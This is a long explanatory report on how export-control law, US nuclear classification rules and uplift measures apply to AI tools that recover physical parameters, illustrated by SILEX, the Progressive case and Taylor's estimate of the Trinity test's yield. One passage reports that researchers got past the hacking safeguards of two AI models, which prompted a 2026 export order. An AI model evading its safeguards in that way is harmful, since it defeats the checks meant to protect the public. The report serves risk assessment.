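The biggest gap in the EAR is the deliberate exclusion of unclassified technology and software that is available to the public with no restrictions on passing it on. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), lists five ways to make material public: subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences, unlimited distribution in any form (including on the internet), and submission for publication. The last covers datasets, formulas and algorithms as well as manuscripts. An author can send these to co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, provided the author intends them to become public if accepted. Two kinds of public material remain controlled: certain encryption software, and files ready to load into a machine that makes firearms or their main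 parts.

A separate exclusion for fundamental research, § 734.8, appears alongside the first in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* (2024). It covers science, engineering and mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The researchers must intend to publish, and they must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. They may still delay publication temporarily to protect a patent, or let a sponsor check that the paper doesn't accidentally reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied.

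The fundamental research exclusion covers the results of research, not controlled material used to produce them. If a company lends a university a controlled simulator, the simulator stays controlled. Using public data also doesn't make a result public. If an agent recovers a new value from public measurements, that value isn't public until someone publishes it, although it may qualify as fundamental research before then.

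Once researchers decide to keep a result restricted, it becomes subject to the EAR. A team that withholds its surrogate's weights (the numbers a network learns in training) for fear of misuse therefore brings them under the regulations, whereas posting them online would take them out. The exclusions exist to support open science, so they don't show whether a result is safe. A lawful release can still help someone who wants to misuse it, and an exporter can need a licence for something harmless, such as a trivial detail of a military aircraft.

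An item can also fall outside the EAR because a different agency controls it. The State Department controls munitions, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls exports of reactor equipment, and the Department of Energy controls technology for producing special nuclear material, which is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The reviewer has to check those agencies' rules separately.

### The number, the code and the surrogate

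A recovery project typically produces up to three things, and the rules can treat each one differently.

| Object | Legal type | What decides whether the list covers it | What takes it outside the EAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered parameter | Technology, if someone needs it to develop, produce or use an item | Whether it is peculiarly responsible for a listed item's controlled performance | Publishing the value, or recovering it in fundamental research |
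| Fitting code | Software | Often, whether its makers wrote it for a listed item or for general purposes | Publishing the code |
| Trained surrogate | Software for the program, and arguably technology for the weights | Whether the weights hold information peculiar to a listed item | Publishing the weights; publishing the code alone is not enough |

The fitting code is usually the easiest to clear. Many software entries cover only programs "specially designed" for a listed item, and the definition excludes software developed for general purposes, with no particular commodity in mind. But the makers must be able to show this with documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts. Without such records, even a general-purpose optimiser can't qualify for this exclusion, so it's worth keeping them from the start.

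The surrogate is the hardest case. The laser pulse system from the previous section learned from a million simulator runs, so its surrogate's weights are, in effect, a compressed table of pulses and outcomes. The export control definition of technology includes tables. It also includes "models", but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the word has been there since at least 1996, long before today's AI models existed. For a listed item, the cautious course is to treat the weights as a table.

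This also matters inside the United States, because the EAR treats giving a foreign national there access to controlled technology or source code as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A laboratory could therefore share its fitting code with everyone on a team and still need a licence to show a recovered value to a foreign member.

### Controlling a model by its purpose

Governments controlled simulation software long before AI agents could run it. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of governments that coordinate limits on missile exports, covers software specially designed to model, simulate or integrate the design of the rockets and drones on its list. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which does similar work for conventional arms and dual-use goods, lists software specially designed for military use and for modelling or evaluating weapon systems. Neither list is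 law until member governments write its entries into their own regulations.

These entries control a model by its purpose. The mathematics of airflow is the same for a missile and an airliner, but a program for general aerodynamics doesn't fall under the missile entry just because someone could apply it to a missile.

The EAR contain two other tests from the missile regime, and the difference between them matters for AI tools. Something is "designed or modified" for an application if development gave it properties that make it fit for that application, even if it has other uses. The Bureau's example is a titanium-coated pump designed for a missile, which could also handle corrosive fluids. Something is "usable in" an application if it is suitable for it, whether or not anyone had that application in mind. An ordinary memory circuit built to a military specification meets this second test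 because it is "capable of" operation in a guidance system.

An agent that can operate any simulator would easily pass a purpose test, because nobody designed it for missiles, but it might well fail a "usable in" test. With a library of missile-specific tuning rules, the same agent would probably fail both. A purpose test therefore tends to catch specialised tools, including weak ones, and to miss powerful general ones. A "usable in" test would catch the powerful ones along with a lot of ordinary software. The purpose test seems the better precedent for a physics tool because it leaves most science unrestricted, but passing it isn't evidence of low risk.

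### Restricted Data

Nuclear law goes further than export control, because it can restrict information that someone has worked out but never shared. The eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* defines Restricted Data as all data about three subjects: designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material, and using that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has removed from the category. The definition applies regardless of who produced the data or whether anyone leaked it. New information that fits the definition is presumed to be classified until the Director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification decides otherwise.

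The Director first checks that nobody is classifying the information for a forbidden reason, such as hiding a mistake, avoiding embarrassment or restraining competition. Next come two lists of presumptions, in the eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, which give a starting point but don't settle the matter. Several of them bear directly on physical parameters:

| Presumed unclassified | Presumed Restricted Data |
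|---|---|
| Basic science, including theoretical and experimental physics | Material properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if principally useful only for weapon design and analysis |
| Properties of uranium and plutonium at standard temperature and pressure | Detailed designs of nuclear explosives, including retired ones |
| General descriptions of how nuclear materials are produced | Details of the critical steps or components in producing them |
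| Magnetic confinement fusion | Features of military reactors that civilian ones don't share |

The first two rows show that the same physical quantity can be open under one set of conditions and presumably secret under another. No single classification fits a surrogate that covers both sets, so the reviewer has to check the conditions under which its predictions are valid as well as the quantity it predicts.

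The pulse system and Livermore's design assistant are both tools for inertial confinement fusion. Neither list names that field, so these tools don't get the presumption that a magnetic fusion tool would.

Finally, the Director weighs seven criteria:

1. Whether the information is so well known, or so obvious to a knowledgeable observer, that classifying it would make the whole system less credible.
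2. Whether publishing it would help others counter an American weapon or otherwise put one at risk.
3. Whether it would significantly help potential adversaries to make or improve nuclear weapons, or to produce the materials.
4. Whether it would help terrorists to build a weapon, produce nuclear materials or use them in an attack.
5. Whether publication would harm foreign relations.
6. Whether publication would benefit the public, through debate, education or economic growth.
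7. Whether publication would make a government programme cheaper or more acceptable to the public.

The third and fourth factors are close to a test of uplift, and the first is a crude baseline. The rule gives the factors no weights or scores, so two careful officials could reach different answers. Information is presumed secret while the question is open, but the Director can't classify it if there is significant doubt about the need to do so.

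The department uses the same criteria to decide whether to declassify. A private reviewer can use them as a checklist but can't issue a ruling. The reviewer also can't learn much by asking someone with clearance about a number in the open literature, because that person must not confirm whether the number is accurate or classified.

### SILEX and information nobody leaked

Private work can also become Restricted Data. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must make that decision personally and in writing, and the department must then announce it, without details, in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. According to Secrecy News (2001), the department adopted these limits in 1998 after public interest groups criticised the idea of classifying private work.

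The standard example is SILEX, a process that enriches uranium with lasers. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing it since 1992, and in 1996 the American company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it further. In June 2001, a notice in the Federal Register (2001) announced that the Secretary had classified "certain elements" of the process, without specifying which. Officials told Secrecy News that the process could help to enrich uranium for weapons as well as for power plants. The government had classified something the companies invented themselves, and nobody accused them of obtaining a secret.

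SILEX is weaker evidence of what happens when an inventor resists. A department official described the process as "non-adversarial", and the owners didn't contest it, so the case never tested the power in court.

It also wasn't the first case, although Secrecy News initially reported that it was. In a later correction, Secrecy News quoted the department's classification director, who recalled at least one other, involving a different laser method of separating isotopes. A former director recalled that in the early 1970s the government had considered some of the laser fusion technology of KMS Fusion, a private company, to be classified. Both accounts are recollections, but the second concerns the same broad field as the fusion tools in the previous section. The correction also describes a 1972 public notice in which the Atomic Energy Commission told anyone working on isotope separation to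 report a process once they had demonstrated it.

The correction separates these cases from the 1979 dispute over Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive* magazine. That dispute was about information the government had already generated and classified, whereas SILEX was a new invention. The definition of Restricted Data covers both kinds of information, and a parameter-recovery tool could produce either, by reconstructing a value already in a classified file or by finding something that no government has.

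A developer whose tool may produce nuclear results should ask for advice before running it on the sensitive case, because the output itself may need protection. The Office of Classification takes written questions about its policies from anyone and aims to answer within 60 days. The question should describe the subject but leave out any results.

### Is access to a model an export?

Export control usually covers the transfer of things such as machines, files or drawings, but in 2026 the Commerce Department applied it to the use of an AI model over the internet. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown, the order followed reports that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't block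 only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment a new rule normally involves. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and by 30 June it had lifted the restrictions, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The episode lasted less than three weeks and did not resolve the legal questions.

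One objection is that controlled technology must be for a particular item, and the letter named no item whose development, production or use required the models. An earlier regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, was more specific and listed model weights. But the government never enforced it, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

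The other objection is that using a model may not be an export. Three of the Bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote access to cloud software as outside the rules if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a prompt never sees the weights or the source code. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But the regulations don't count showing a compiled program to a foreign national as a deemed export, even though people can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. The objectors' argument seems stronger under the existing text. Congress is also considering a bill to give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the Bureau doesn't already have it.

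For physics tools, the most important idea in the dispute comes from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, though the government didn't use it. He has suggested that individual *outputs* could count as technology if they are necessary to develop a controlled item. That fits a parameter-recovery service much better than a general chatbot. A service that returns the one value peculiarly responsible for a listed item's performance has plausibly released technology to the user, even if using the service is not an export. The operator of a hosted tool should therefore check what the tool returns and to whom, as well as who can log in.

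Anyone can download an open-weight model. Its weights look like published technology or software, and developers lose control of them once they are posted, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. He argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Requiring a licence before publication would run into free speech law. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that regulation include protections for speech either way.

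China also has export controls. In 2020 it added some AI techniques to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies, and exporters need a licence for the restricted ones. A tool built on a Chinese model may therefore need checking under both systems.

The reviewer should date every legal check because the law can change. The Bureau's rule that took effect on 19 November is mainly about chips, but it also amends the parts of the EAR that contain the definitions and exclusions above. An "is informed" letter can also change one company's legal position immediately.

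## Weighing quantities that are already public

Sorting numbers into public and not public is too coarse for judging risk, though the distinction matters a great deal to lawyers because export control law mostly exempts published information. A number in every physics textbook is public, and in a sense so is a number that a specialist could work out from two obscure papers and a photograph. A tool that supplies the second number helps its user far more.

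### Six grades

It helps to grade a quantity by how hard it is to get without the tool.

| Grade | Example | What a correct recovery adds |
|---|---|---|
| In standard textbooks | Specific heat of water | Nothing |
| In scattered papers | Electrode porosities of well-studied batteries | Saved time |
| Published with conflicting values | Energy of the first nuclear test, today | A choice among the values |
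| Derivable from public data by an expert | The same energy, for someone who has only the photographs | A skill the user lacks |
| Rumoured but unconfirmed | Leaked capacity of an unreleased phone battery | Confirmation |
| Not public | Electrode porosity of a prototype that has never left the factory | New knowledge |

These grades measure availability, not danger. The prototype's porosity is secret and almost certainly harmless.

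The availability of the data needed to derive a quantity matters as much as whether its value has been published. Once the prototype goes on sale, anyone can buy one and record its voltage curve, so the porosity moves from "not public" towards "derivable" even if the maker never publishes it. The reviewer should therefore date each grade and also specify the precision it applies to, because a rough figure can be widely published while the exact one remains secret.

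### Taylor and the Trinity photographs

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. In a popular but inaccurate story, the British mathematician G. I. Taylor later worked out the explosion's energy, which was secret, from a single picture in *Life* magazine. The real history is a better guide to what public data can reveal.

The theory came first. In 1941, Taylor, in *The formation of a blast wave by a very intense explosion. I*, set out for Britain's civil defence authorities what such a bomb would do to the air around it. He treated the bomb as a point that suddenly releases energy E into air of density ρ, and asked how the radius R of the shock wave grows with time t. The units alone almost answer the question. Energy has units of kg·m²/s². Of the other quantities, only density contains kilograms, so E must be proportional to ρ. That leaves m⁵/s²,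 which R⁵/t² supplies:

E = K · ρR⁵/t²

K is a pure number close to 1. Deakin (2011), in *The First Atomic Test*, points out that Taylor didn't take this shortcut, although many accounts credit him with it. Taylor solved the equations for the moving gas, which also let him calculate K.

In 1947 the American government declassified a film of the explosion whose frames carried exact times and a scale in metres. Taylor, in *The formation of a blast wave by a very intense explosion. II*, used 25 radii, from 0.1 to 62 thousandths of a second after detonation. At 25 thousandths, for example, the radius was 130 metres. With air at 1.25 kg/m³,

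ρR⁵/t² = 1.25 × 130⁵ / 0.025² ≈ 7.4 × 10¹³ joules

At Taylor's rate of 4.25 × 10⁹ joules per ton of TNT, that is about 17,500 tons. Multiplying by his K of 0.856 gives about 15,000. Taylor fitted a line to the whole series instead of relying on one frame, and got 16,800 tons. The points fell very close to the predicted line, except for the earliest, taken when the fireball was too small for the point approximation to work.

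For decades the official yield of the Trinity test was 21,000 tons. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) raised the figure to 24,800, give or take 2,000, based on analysis at Los Alamos National Laboratory of glassy debris from the test site. Taylor's estimate was therefore 20% below the old value and 32% below the new one. Some shortfall was to be expected, since his method leaves out energy that radiated beyond the fireball.

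The weak point was K, which depends on γ, the ratio of the two specific heats of air. Nobody could measure γ inside a nuclear fireball, and Taylor's formula gives 34,000 tons if γ is 1.2 but 9,500 if it is 1.667. The photographs determine the ratio E/K but not E and K separately, just as the lime's temperature curve determined λ but not C and h. Taylor used the everyday value of 1.4 because he judged that two high-temperature effects roughly cancelled. He thought an alternative calculation that ignored radiation was less accurate, but its result of 23,700 tons is closer to the 2021 figure than his estimate using 1.4.

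Better software wouldn't have helped Taylor much. Mone and Seshadri (2024), in *Revisiting Taylor and the Trinity Test*, traced the fireball with modern image tools and recalculated K by computer, getting 0.852. Errors in the radius matter more because the formula raises it to the fifth power, so a 1% error in R becomes a 5% error in E. In one frame their radius differed from Taylor's by 2.3 metres, which changed the energy by about 3,000 tons. The problem required an expert's judgement about hot air, and a tool that supplies such judgement supplies the skill in the fourth row of the table.

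Deakin writes that the yield of the Trinity test was still classified when Taylor published his estimate, and that the US army mildly admonished him for publishing. The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Trinity's cloud (1945)*, notes that officials had already released a rough figure of 20,000 tons, so estimating the yield did not expose much. Both accounts can be true if the rough figure was public and the exact one wasn't. US rules still make a similar distinction. Under the eCFR, the yield range of a past test, such as "20-150 kilotons", is presumed unclassified, but specific yields that bear on the military use of weapons are presumed classified.

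Deakin also suspects that the army may have been surprised that anyone could calculate the yield from its pictures. Wellerstein's evidence suggests otherwise. In 1946 officials considered what the photographs might reveal before releasing more, and they had the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, study how the fireball's radius grew in the first moments. The method was public too, because the Soviet scientist Leonid Sedov published an equivalent solution in 1946. From 1947, a capable reader could therefore have done Taylor's calculation using Sedov's paper and an American film.

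The director of Los Alamos sent Taylor clearer prints, and the British Ministry of Supply lent him other declassified photographs. A quantity graded "derivable from public data" can often be derived only by someone with rare skills and good contacts, so a reviewer who uses that grade should specify who could derive it.

None of this taught anyone to build a bomb, because Taylor's model represents the bomb only as a point that releases energy. The equations contain nothing about what is at that point, so two different devices with the same yield would produce the same fireball. No method of inverting the model can recover the bomb's design. The reviewer can make the same check on any tool by listing the parameters of its forward model. The tool cannot recover a sensitive quantity that neither appears in the list nor follows from it.

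A quantity such as yield can be useless for building a device and still help someone plan for one or detect one. Taylor wanted to predict blast damage, and Wellerstein thinks officials worried that accurate yield figures would let the Soviet Union check its own monitoring of tests.

Today the yield belongs in the third row of the table, because the published values disagree. Los Alamos first estimated 18,000 tons, with an uncertainty of about 20%. *Project Trinity, 1945-1946*, a history of the test, gives 19,000. Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, cite two earlier outside studies of the debris that found 13,000 and 40,000. Their own result is 9,100, which they take to cover only part of the energy. Selby and colleagues traced the official 21,000 to internal memos from 1963, whose author had adjusted the original data using two later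 tests at a different site.

Rerunning Taylor's calculation can't settle which published value is right, because the uncertainty in γ alone covers almost their whole range. A value recovered by an AI tool helps someone choose among the published values only if its error is smaller than the differences between them.

### Confirmation

Someone who finds a number on the internet often can't tell whether it is right. For nuclear secrets, the US government treats telling them as a harm in itself, even though the number may already be widely available. The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) sets out a "no comment" policy for employees and contractors with access to classified information. When they come across such information in the open literature, they must not do anything that would let an outsider locate it, or confirm that it is classified or technically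 accurate. The department reasons that a reader gains something by learning which published information to believe.

Under training slides from the Department of Energy (2014), an employee may send a colleague a link to a web page with the note "FYI", but not with "Check out paragraph 3". Commenting on accuracy includes commenting on whether something will work, so an employee mustn't joke that a published design is hopeless, since that would help readers avoid a design that fails. Declining to comment can also reveal an answer. If an official says "no" when asked about weapons in two countries and "no comment" about a third, everyone can guess the answer for the third. The bulletin is twelve years old, but the underlying rule is still in the federal regulations.

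A parameter-recovery tool has no security clearance and no inside knowledge. It can still confirm a rumour if it works from independent data and is usually right. Suppose a user thinks a rumoured value has a 30% chance of being correct. When a rumour is true, the tool's answer matches it 90% of the time, and when a rumour is false, 10% of the time. If the tool's answer matches, Bayes' rule raises the chance to

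(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79%

Now suppose the search begins at the rumoured value and tends to stay near it, so that the answer matches 90% of the time whether the rumour is true or false. The same formula then gives 30%, the probability the user started with. This failure is realistic because the battery agent described earlier begins its search from published values, and the cosmology agent matched its target with several parameters still wrong.

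A reviewer can test whether a tool is able to confirm a public value by trying it on a harmless system whose true value is known. The reviewer starts the search from several false values and checks whether the answers converge on the true one. If the answers stay near their starting values, the tool can't confirm much.

The department's warning about silence also applies to hosted tools. If a service returns a property for nine materials and refuses for the tenth, users may infer that the tenth matters. Refusing the whole class reveals less, but it also denies legitimate users more results. Developers should be equally careful with validation tables. A table showing that a tool reproduces the correct value of a sensitive quantity would confirm that value to every reader, even those who never use the tool. Developers can demonstrate the tool's accuracy just as well with similar, harmless quantities.

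### Compilation and the *Progressive* case

Most scattered information is useless to someone who doesn't know which pieces belong together. The best-known legal fight over piecing such information together is the 1979 *Progressive* case, in which the US government asked a court to block an article on the hydrogen bomb by the freelance writer Howard Morland.

The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. The government denied that, but also argued that it could censor public information if someone had combined it into a whole that would cause direct and irreparable harm. In *'Born Classified'* (1979), the lawyer James Goodale objected to this use of the Restricted Data rules, which can apply even when nothing has been leaked.

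Judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, sided with the government and issued a preliminary injunction. He found that the article contained vital concepts that weren't public. Even for the parts that were public, he gave weight to "the human skills and expertise involved in writing this article". Morland had to recognise which facts were relevant, ask the right questions and guess well. The judge cited the *Life* magazine version of Taylor's calculation as an example of what such a person can do.

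Warren didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industrial base and a team of capable scientists. He worried that it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He gave the example of French physicists working on the chain reaction in the late 1930s, who didn't fully account for the fact that neutrons from one fission can cause further fissions. The idea looks elementary now, but no nuclear physicist noticed the oversight for about a year, and one correct sentence would have saved the French physicists that time.

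According to a defence affidavit in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, an expert panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could reach the same ideas from public documents and logical reasoning. This is closer to Warren's view than it appears. If the affidavit was right, experts could derive the ideas, and the disagreement was over whether that should count as being public.

The case also gave readers who had doubted a freelance writer's account of the bomb strong reason to believe it. The managing editor had sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to verify the technical accuracy. The department replied that parts of the article were secret. Warren's published findings for the federal court then described the article as more "comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than anything in the public literature.

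According to MTSU (Middle Tennessee State University), a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, appeared in print with much of the same material, the injunction was lifted, and *The Progressive* ran its article that November. The case is a weak precedent for restricting compilations because Warren's ruling was preliminary and rested partly on concepts he thought were new, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could decide whether he was right.

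*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on government classification practice, separates two kinds of compilation. In one, a clerk gathers and orders existing facts, as in a table of road distances between cities. In the other, an expert adds something of substance by selecting, discarding or commenting. The chapter argues that the first kind should never be classified if its parts aren't. It relies on what the department's classifiers call the keystone principle, which requires at least one piece of any secret to be classified.

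The chapter also argues that unclassified items each do zero damage, and any number of zeros still adds up to zero. This is less convincing, because the damage from a combination can exceed the sum of the damage from its parts. For example, if a lock opens with three numbers, each from 1 to 40, a thief who knows one number still has 1,600 combinations to try, while a thief who knows all three can open it at once. The keystone principle sensibly recommends keeping one of the numbers secret, but only someone who controls the numbers can do that. A reviewer looking at three papers by three independent groups has nothing left to withhold. The principle shows that restricting the compilation would be futile against an adversary who can assemble it, but the compilation could still help an adversary who can't.

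Other officials have been willing to classify mere collections, particularly complete ones. In the chapter's hypothetical case, the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are secret, but nobody could say whether to classify a list of 23, or of 499. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, has looked for an added factor instead. Its guidance allows classifying the fact that a compilation is complete for its purpose or that it represents an official evaluation, neither of which appears in any of the individual parts.

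An AI agent can find every published porosity for a battery and list them with their sources, which is clerical work done very quickly. It can also discard the values measured under the wrong conditions and recommend one of the rest, which is expert work. The reviewer should look at what the tool returns, because a ranked answer with reasons adds more than a long list, provided that the ranking is right.

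### Is public information ever uplift?

A developer may argue that a tool that returns only public numbers can't give uplift, because anyone can already read them. Chen and colleagues relied on this argument for their battery agent. The argument is correct for a textbook constant.

The argument that a tool adds no risk by recovering a public value is weaker when that value is hard to find or identify. A person may not find it, or may find several values and pick the wrong one. Finding, selecting and checking values is much of what experts are paid to do. Suppose there are ten published values, only one is right, and each takes a month to try in a workshop. Someone who can't tell them apart will need five or six months on average. A tool that reliably picks the right value saves that time without revealing anything unpublished.

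This reply could justify restricting almost anything. If sparing readers some work counts as uplift, teaching physics is a proliferation risk, because textbooks, review articles, lecture courses and reference librarians also save people the work of finding, selecting and checking information.

This worry has precedents. During the *Progressive* dispute, the government classified a letter from scientists that listed public sources. In 2015 the physicist Ken Ford, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, published a history of the project. The Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015) recounts that the Department of Energy had asked for extensive changes. Ford published anyway because he had tried hard to leave out anything still secret and was convinced that the book could do no harm. The Federation did not think the department had acted in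 bad faith. Even officials acting in good faith will object to many books if they treat every hint as a possible confirmation.

Both sides have a point, but the objection about textbooks is a reason to measure how much time a source saves, not to ignore the saving. If ten good textbooks already explain a subject, an eleventh saves readers very little time, and so does a tool that repeats a published review. The saving also has to matter for a harmful purpose. Cutting six months from the search for a battery's porosity matters only commercially, while the same saving on a step that has been holding up a weapons programme is serious, but only if the people involved could complete the other steps. Nearly all textbooks and most physics tools easily pass these tests.

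### The evidence that decides a case

Arguments about what "anyone" could find are rarely tested, so it is better to have someone search. The searcher should not know the answer, and should have roughly the background of the user who causes concern and the public tools that user would have, including a general-purpose chatbot. The reviewer then records how long the search took, which values the searcher found, which one they would rely on, and how confident they were.

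The reviewer can then compare the results with the table. If the searcher finds the right value in an afternoon and trusts it, the tool would have saved an afternoon. If the searcher finds six values and confidently picks a wrong one, the tool would have provided the right one. If the searcher finds only raw data and can't use them, the reviewer should ask a specialist to try the derivation. If the specialist succeeds in a week, the tool replaces a week of specialist work and the effort of finding a specialist who will help. Finding that specialist may be the larger obstacle, because a person with harmful plans can't easily ask around.

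One search isn't strong evidence of whether the public can find a value, especially when the search fails. Another searcher might know a better keyword or read Russian, as Sedov's 1946 paper would have required. A success is more informative because it proves that at least one such person could find the value. Several searchers with different backgrounds would give a much better estimate, and a reviewer who can run only one search should treat a failure as provisional.

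Searching for a sensitive quantity is itself hazardous, because the searcher's notes would gather the relevant sources in one place and the reviewer's remarks would mark the correct one. It is safer to search for a harmless quantity that is about as obscure, in a field with a similar literature. How well the substitute matches is a matter of judgement, and the reviewer should record the reasons for choosing it.

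## Measuring how much a recovery narrows the unknown

A literature search often gives a rough value, which a tool can then make more precise. Suppose handbooks give the thermal conductivity of a packing foam with an uncertainty of 20%, and a tool that fits a simulator to temperature readings reduces this to 5%. (Both figures are standard deviations, so the true value has about a 68% chance of being that close to the estimate.) Information theory can express the improvement as a single number, which helps in comparing tools but doesn't measure uplift.

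### Bits and tolerances

Entropy measures how widely someone's beliefs are spread over the possible values θ:

H = −Σ p(θ) · log₂ p(θ)

The unit is the bit. Information gain is the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior, and each bit amounts to halving the range of plausible values. If both distributions are bell curves, the gain is simply

gain = log₂(σ_prior / σ_posterior)

where σ is the standard deviation. For the foam, that is log₂(20/5) = 2 bits.

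Whether those 2 bits matter depends on the tolerance t, which is how close an estimate must be to the true value to serve a given purpose. The chance that the central estimate is close enough is erf(t / (σ√2)), where erf is the error function, available in any spreadsheet.

| Tolerance | Chance of a good enough value before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 31% |
| 10% | 38% | 95% |
| 40% | 95% | Almost 100% |

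All three rows describe the same 2-bit narrowing. Someone insulating a shed can tolerate a 40% error and so could have used the handbook instead, while someone who needs an error within 2% will probably fail even with the recovered value.

A reviewer may not know the tolerance, especially for a hazardous purpose, where the figure may be sensitive. But they can still work out which tolerances would make the recovery important. Here the recovery adds more than ten percentage points for any tolerance between about 1% and 32%, and the gain peaks at 58 points near 9%.

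The table assumes that the user gets one attempt. If the user can test values, bits are a more meaningful measure. With a tolerance of 2%, each attempt covers a window 4% wide, so a 95% chance of success takes about 20 attempts before the recovery and five after it. Two bits always cut the number of attempts to roughly a quarter. As with simulator runs, how much that helps depends on what each attempt requires.

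Many purposes also require several quantities. If someone needs three independent values to within 10% and knows each to 20%, the chance that all three are close enough is about 6%. Improving one estimate to 5% raises the chance to only 14%, while improving all three to 5% raises it to 87%.

Computer security has a general way to handle such differences. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) describes an attacker's benefit with a function that scores each guess about a secret. The function can reward a close guess (as the tolerance calculation does), a guess about part of the secret or one of its properties, or a correct guess within a set number of tries.

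The choice of function can reverse a ranking. For example, two tools might each search a huge number of equally likely values. The first always narrows them to eight. The second finds the exact value one time in eight, and the user can tell when it has, but otherwise it is useless. With either tool, a single best guess is right one time in eight. The first tool is better for a user who can try eight values, and the second is better for a user who must avoid a wrong guess.

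### Why a recovery can look better than it is

These calculations assume the posterior is correct. Suppose the handbook's central value for the foam was exactly right, and the tool moves it 15% away while reporting an uncertainty of 5%. The entropy has fallen by 2 bits, and the calculated chance of being within 10% is still 95%, but the tool has replaced a correct value with one that is useless for work that needs 10% accuracy.

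Parameters that the data can't identify are a common cause of false precision. In *Surrogate-accelerated parameterisation of physics-based Li-ion battery models*, Gümrükçüoğlu, Pearson and colleagues (2026) fitted a battery model to nearly two hours of simulated driving, matching the voltage to about 1 millivolt and recovering the electrode capacities to within about 2%. But over much of the drive, the negative electrode's voltage hardly depended on how much lithium its surface held, so very different diffusion rates produced practically the same curve. The estimated diffusion times for the two electrodes were almost 50% too low. This error exaggerates the failure, because each diffusion time is an average that includes lithium levels the test never reached. Within the tested range, the positive electrode's diffusion rate was estimated well.

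Another of their parameters describes how diffusion in the electrolyte slows as the salt gets more concentrated. The estimate was only 13% off, but any value in the permitted range would have changed the voltage by less than a millivolt, as long as the electrolyte's diffusion time changed to compensate. The estimate therefore probably comes largely from the prior, which drew on a database of published battery parameters. A user who has never seen the database still learns something from the tool, but most of it is published information packaged with the software. The reviewer should measure the gain relative to what the user already knew, not relative to the tool's built-in prior.

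Non-identifiability also offers no protection when someone needs only a combination of parameters that the data do determine. Predicting how fast the lime will warm requires λ, not C and h separately. *Threshold Geometry, Bifurcation, and Data-Driven Analysis of a Vaccination-Treatment Model* (2026) found the same pattern in a model of hepatitis B, where the data strongly constrained the model's outputs but left several individual parameters loosely constrained.

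Correlated errors cause a different kind of false precision. If one reading of the foam's conductivity has an error of 20%, the average of 16 independent readings has an error of 20%/√16 = 5%, which is again a gain of 2 bits. But if one badly mounted sensor took all the readings, their errors may be correlated. With a correlation ρ between every pair of n readings, the error of the average is

σ · √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

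For ρ = 0.5 that is 14.6%, a gain of less than half a bit, and extra readings can never bring it below 14.1%. Software that assumes independence will report 5%. Gümrükçüoğlu and colleagues treated their 6,968 voltage errors as independent and call this a pragmatic choice, since the errors may be correlated over time. Under that assumption, recording the voltage twice a second instead of once seems to add about half a bit on every well-determined parameter, even if the extra readings add no new information.

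A wrong forward model is worse because a good fit can hide it completely. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) gives the minimal example of a simulator that adds a fixed offset to its output. This simulator can match the data perfectly, but only at a parameter value that is wrong by the size of the offset, and more data make that wrong value look more certain.

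In *When precision exceeds fidelity*, Yantovski-Barth, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated the mass of the black hole at the centre of a galaxy from the motion of the surrounding gas, using five models of how the galaxy's stars are distributed. The models' estimates differed by 2 to 20 times the uncertainty each reported. In the most extreme case, the reported uncertainty was about 1% and the spread between models was about 20%. If the spread is the better guide to the real uncertainty, relying on a single model's posterior in that case would overstate the information gained by more than four bits.

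Part of the error came from a simplified description of the gas's brightness that all five models used. With the blurrier of two sets of telescope data, three of the models could compensate for that mistake by shifting mass between the stars and the black hole. This improved the fit but made the black hole 22% to 66% too heavy, so choosing the best-fitting model would have favored a wrong mass.

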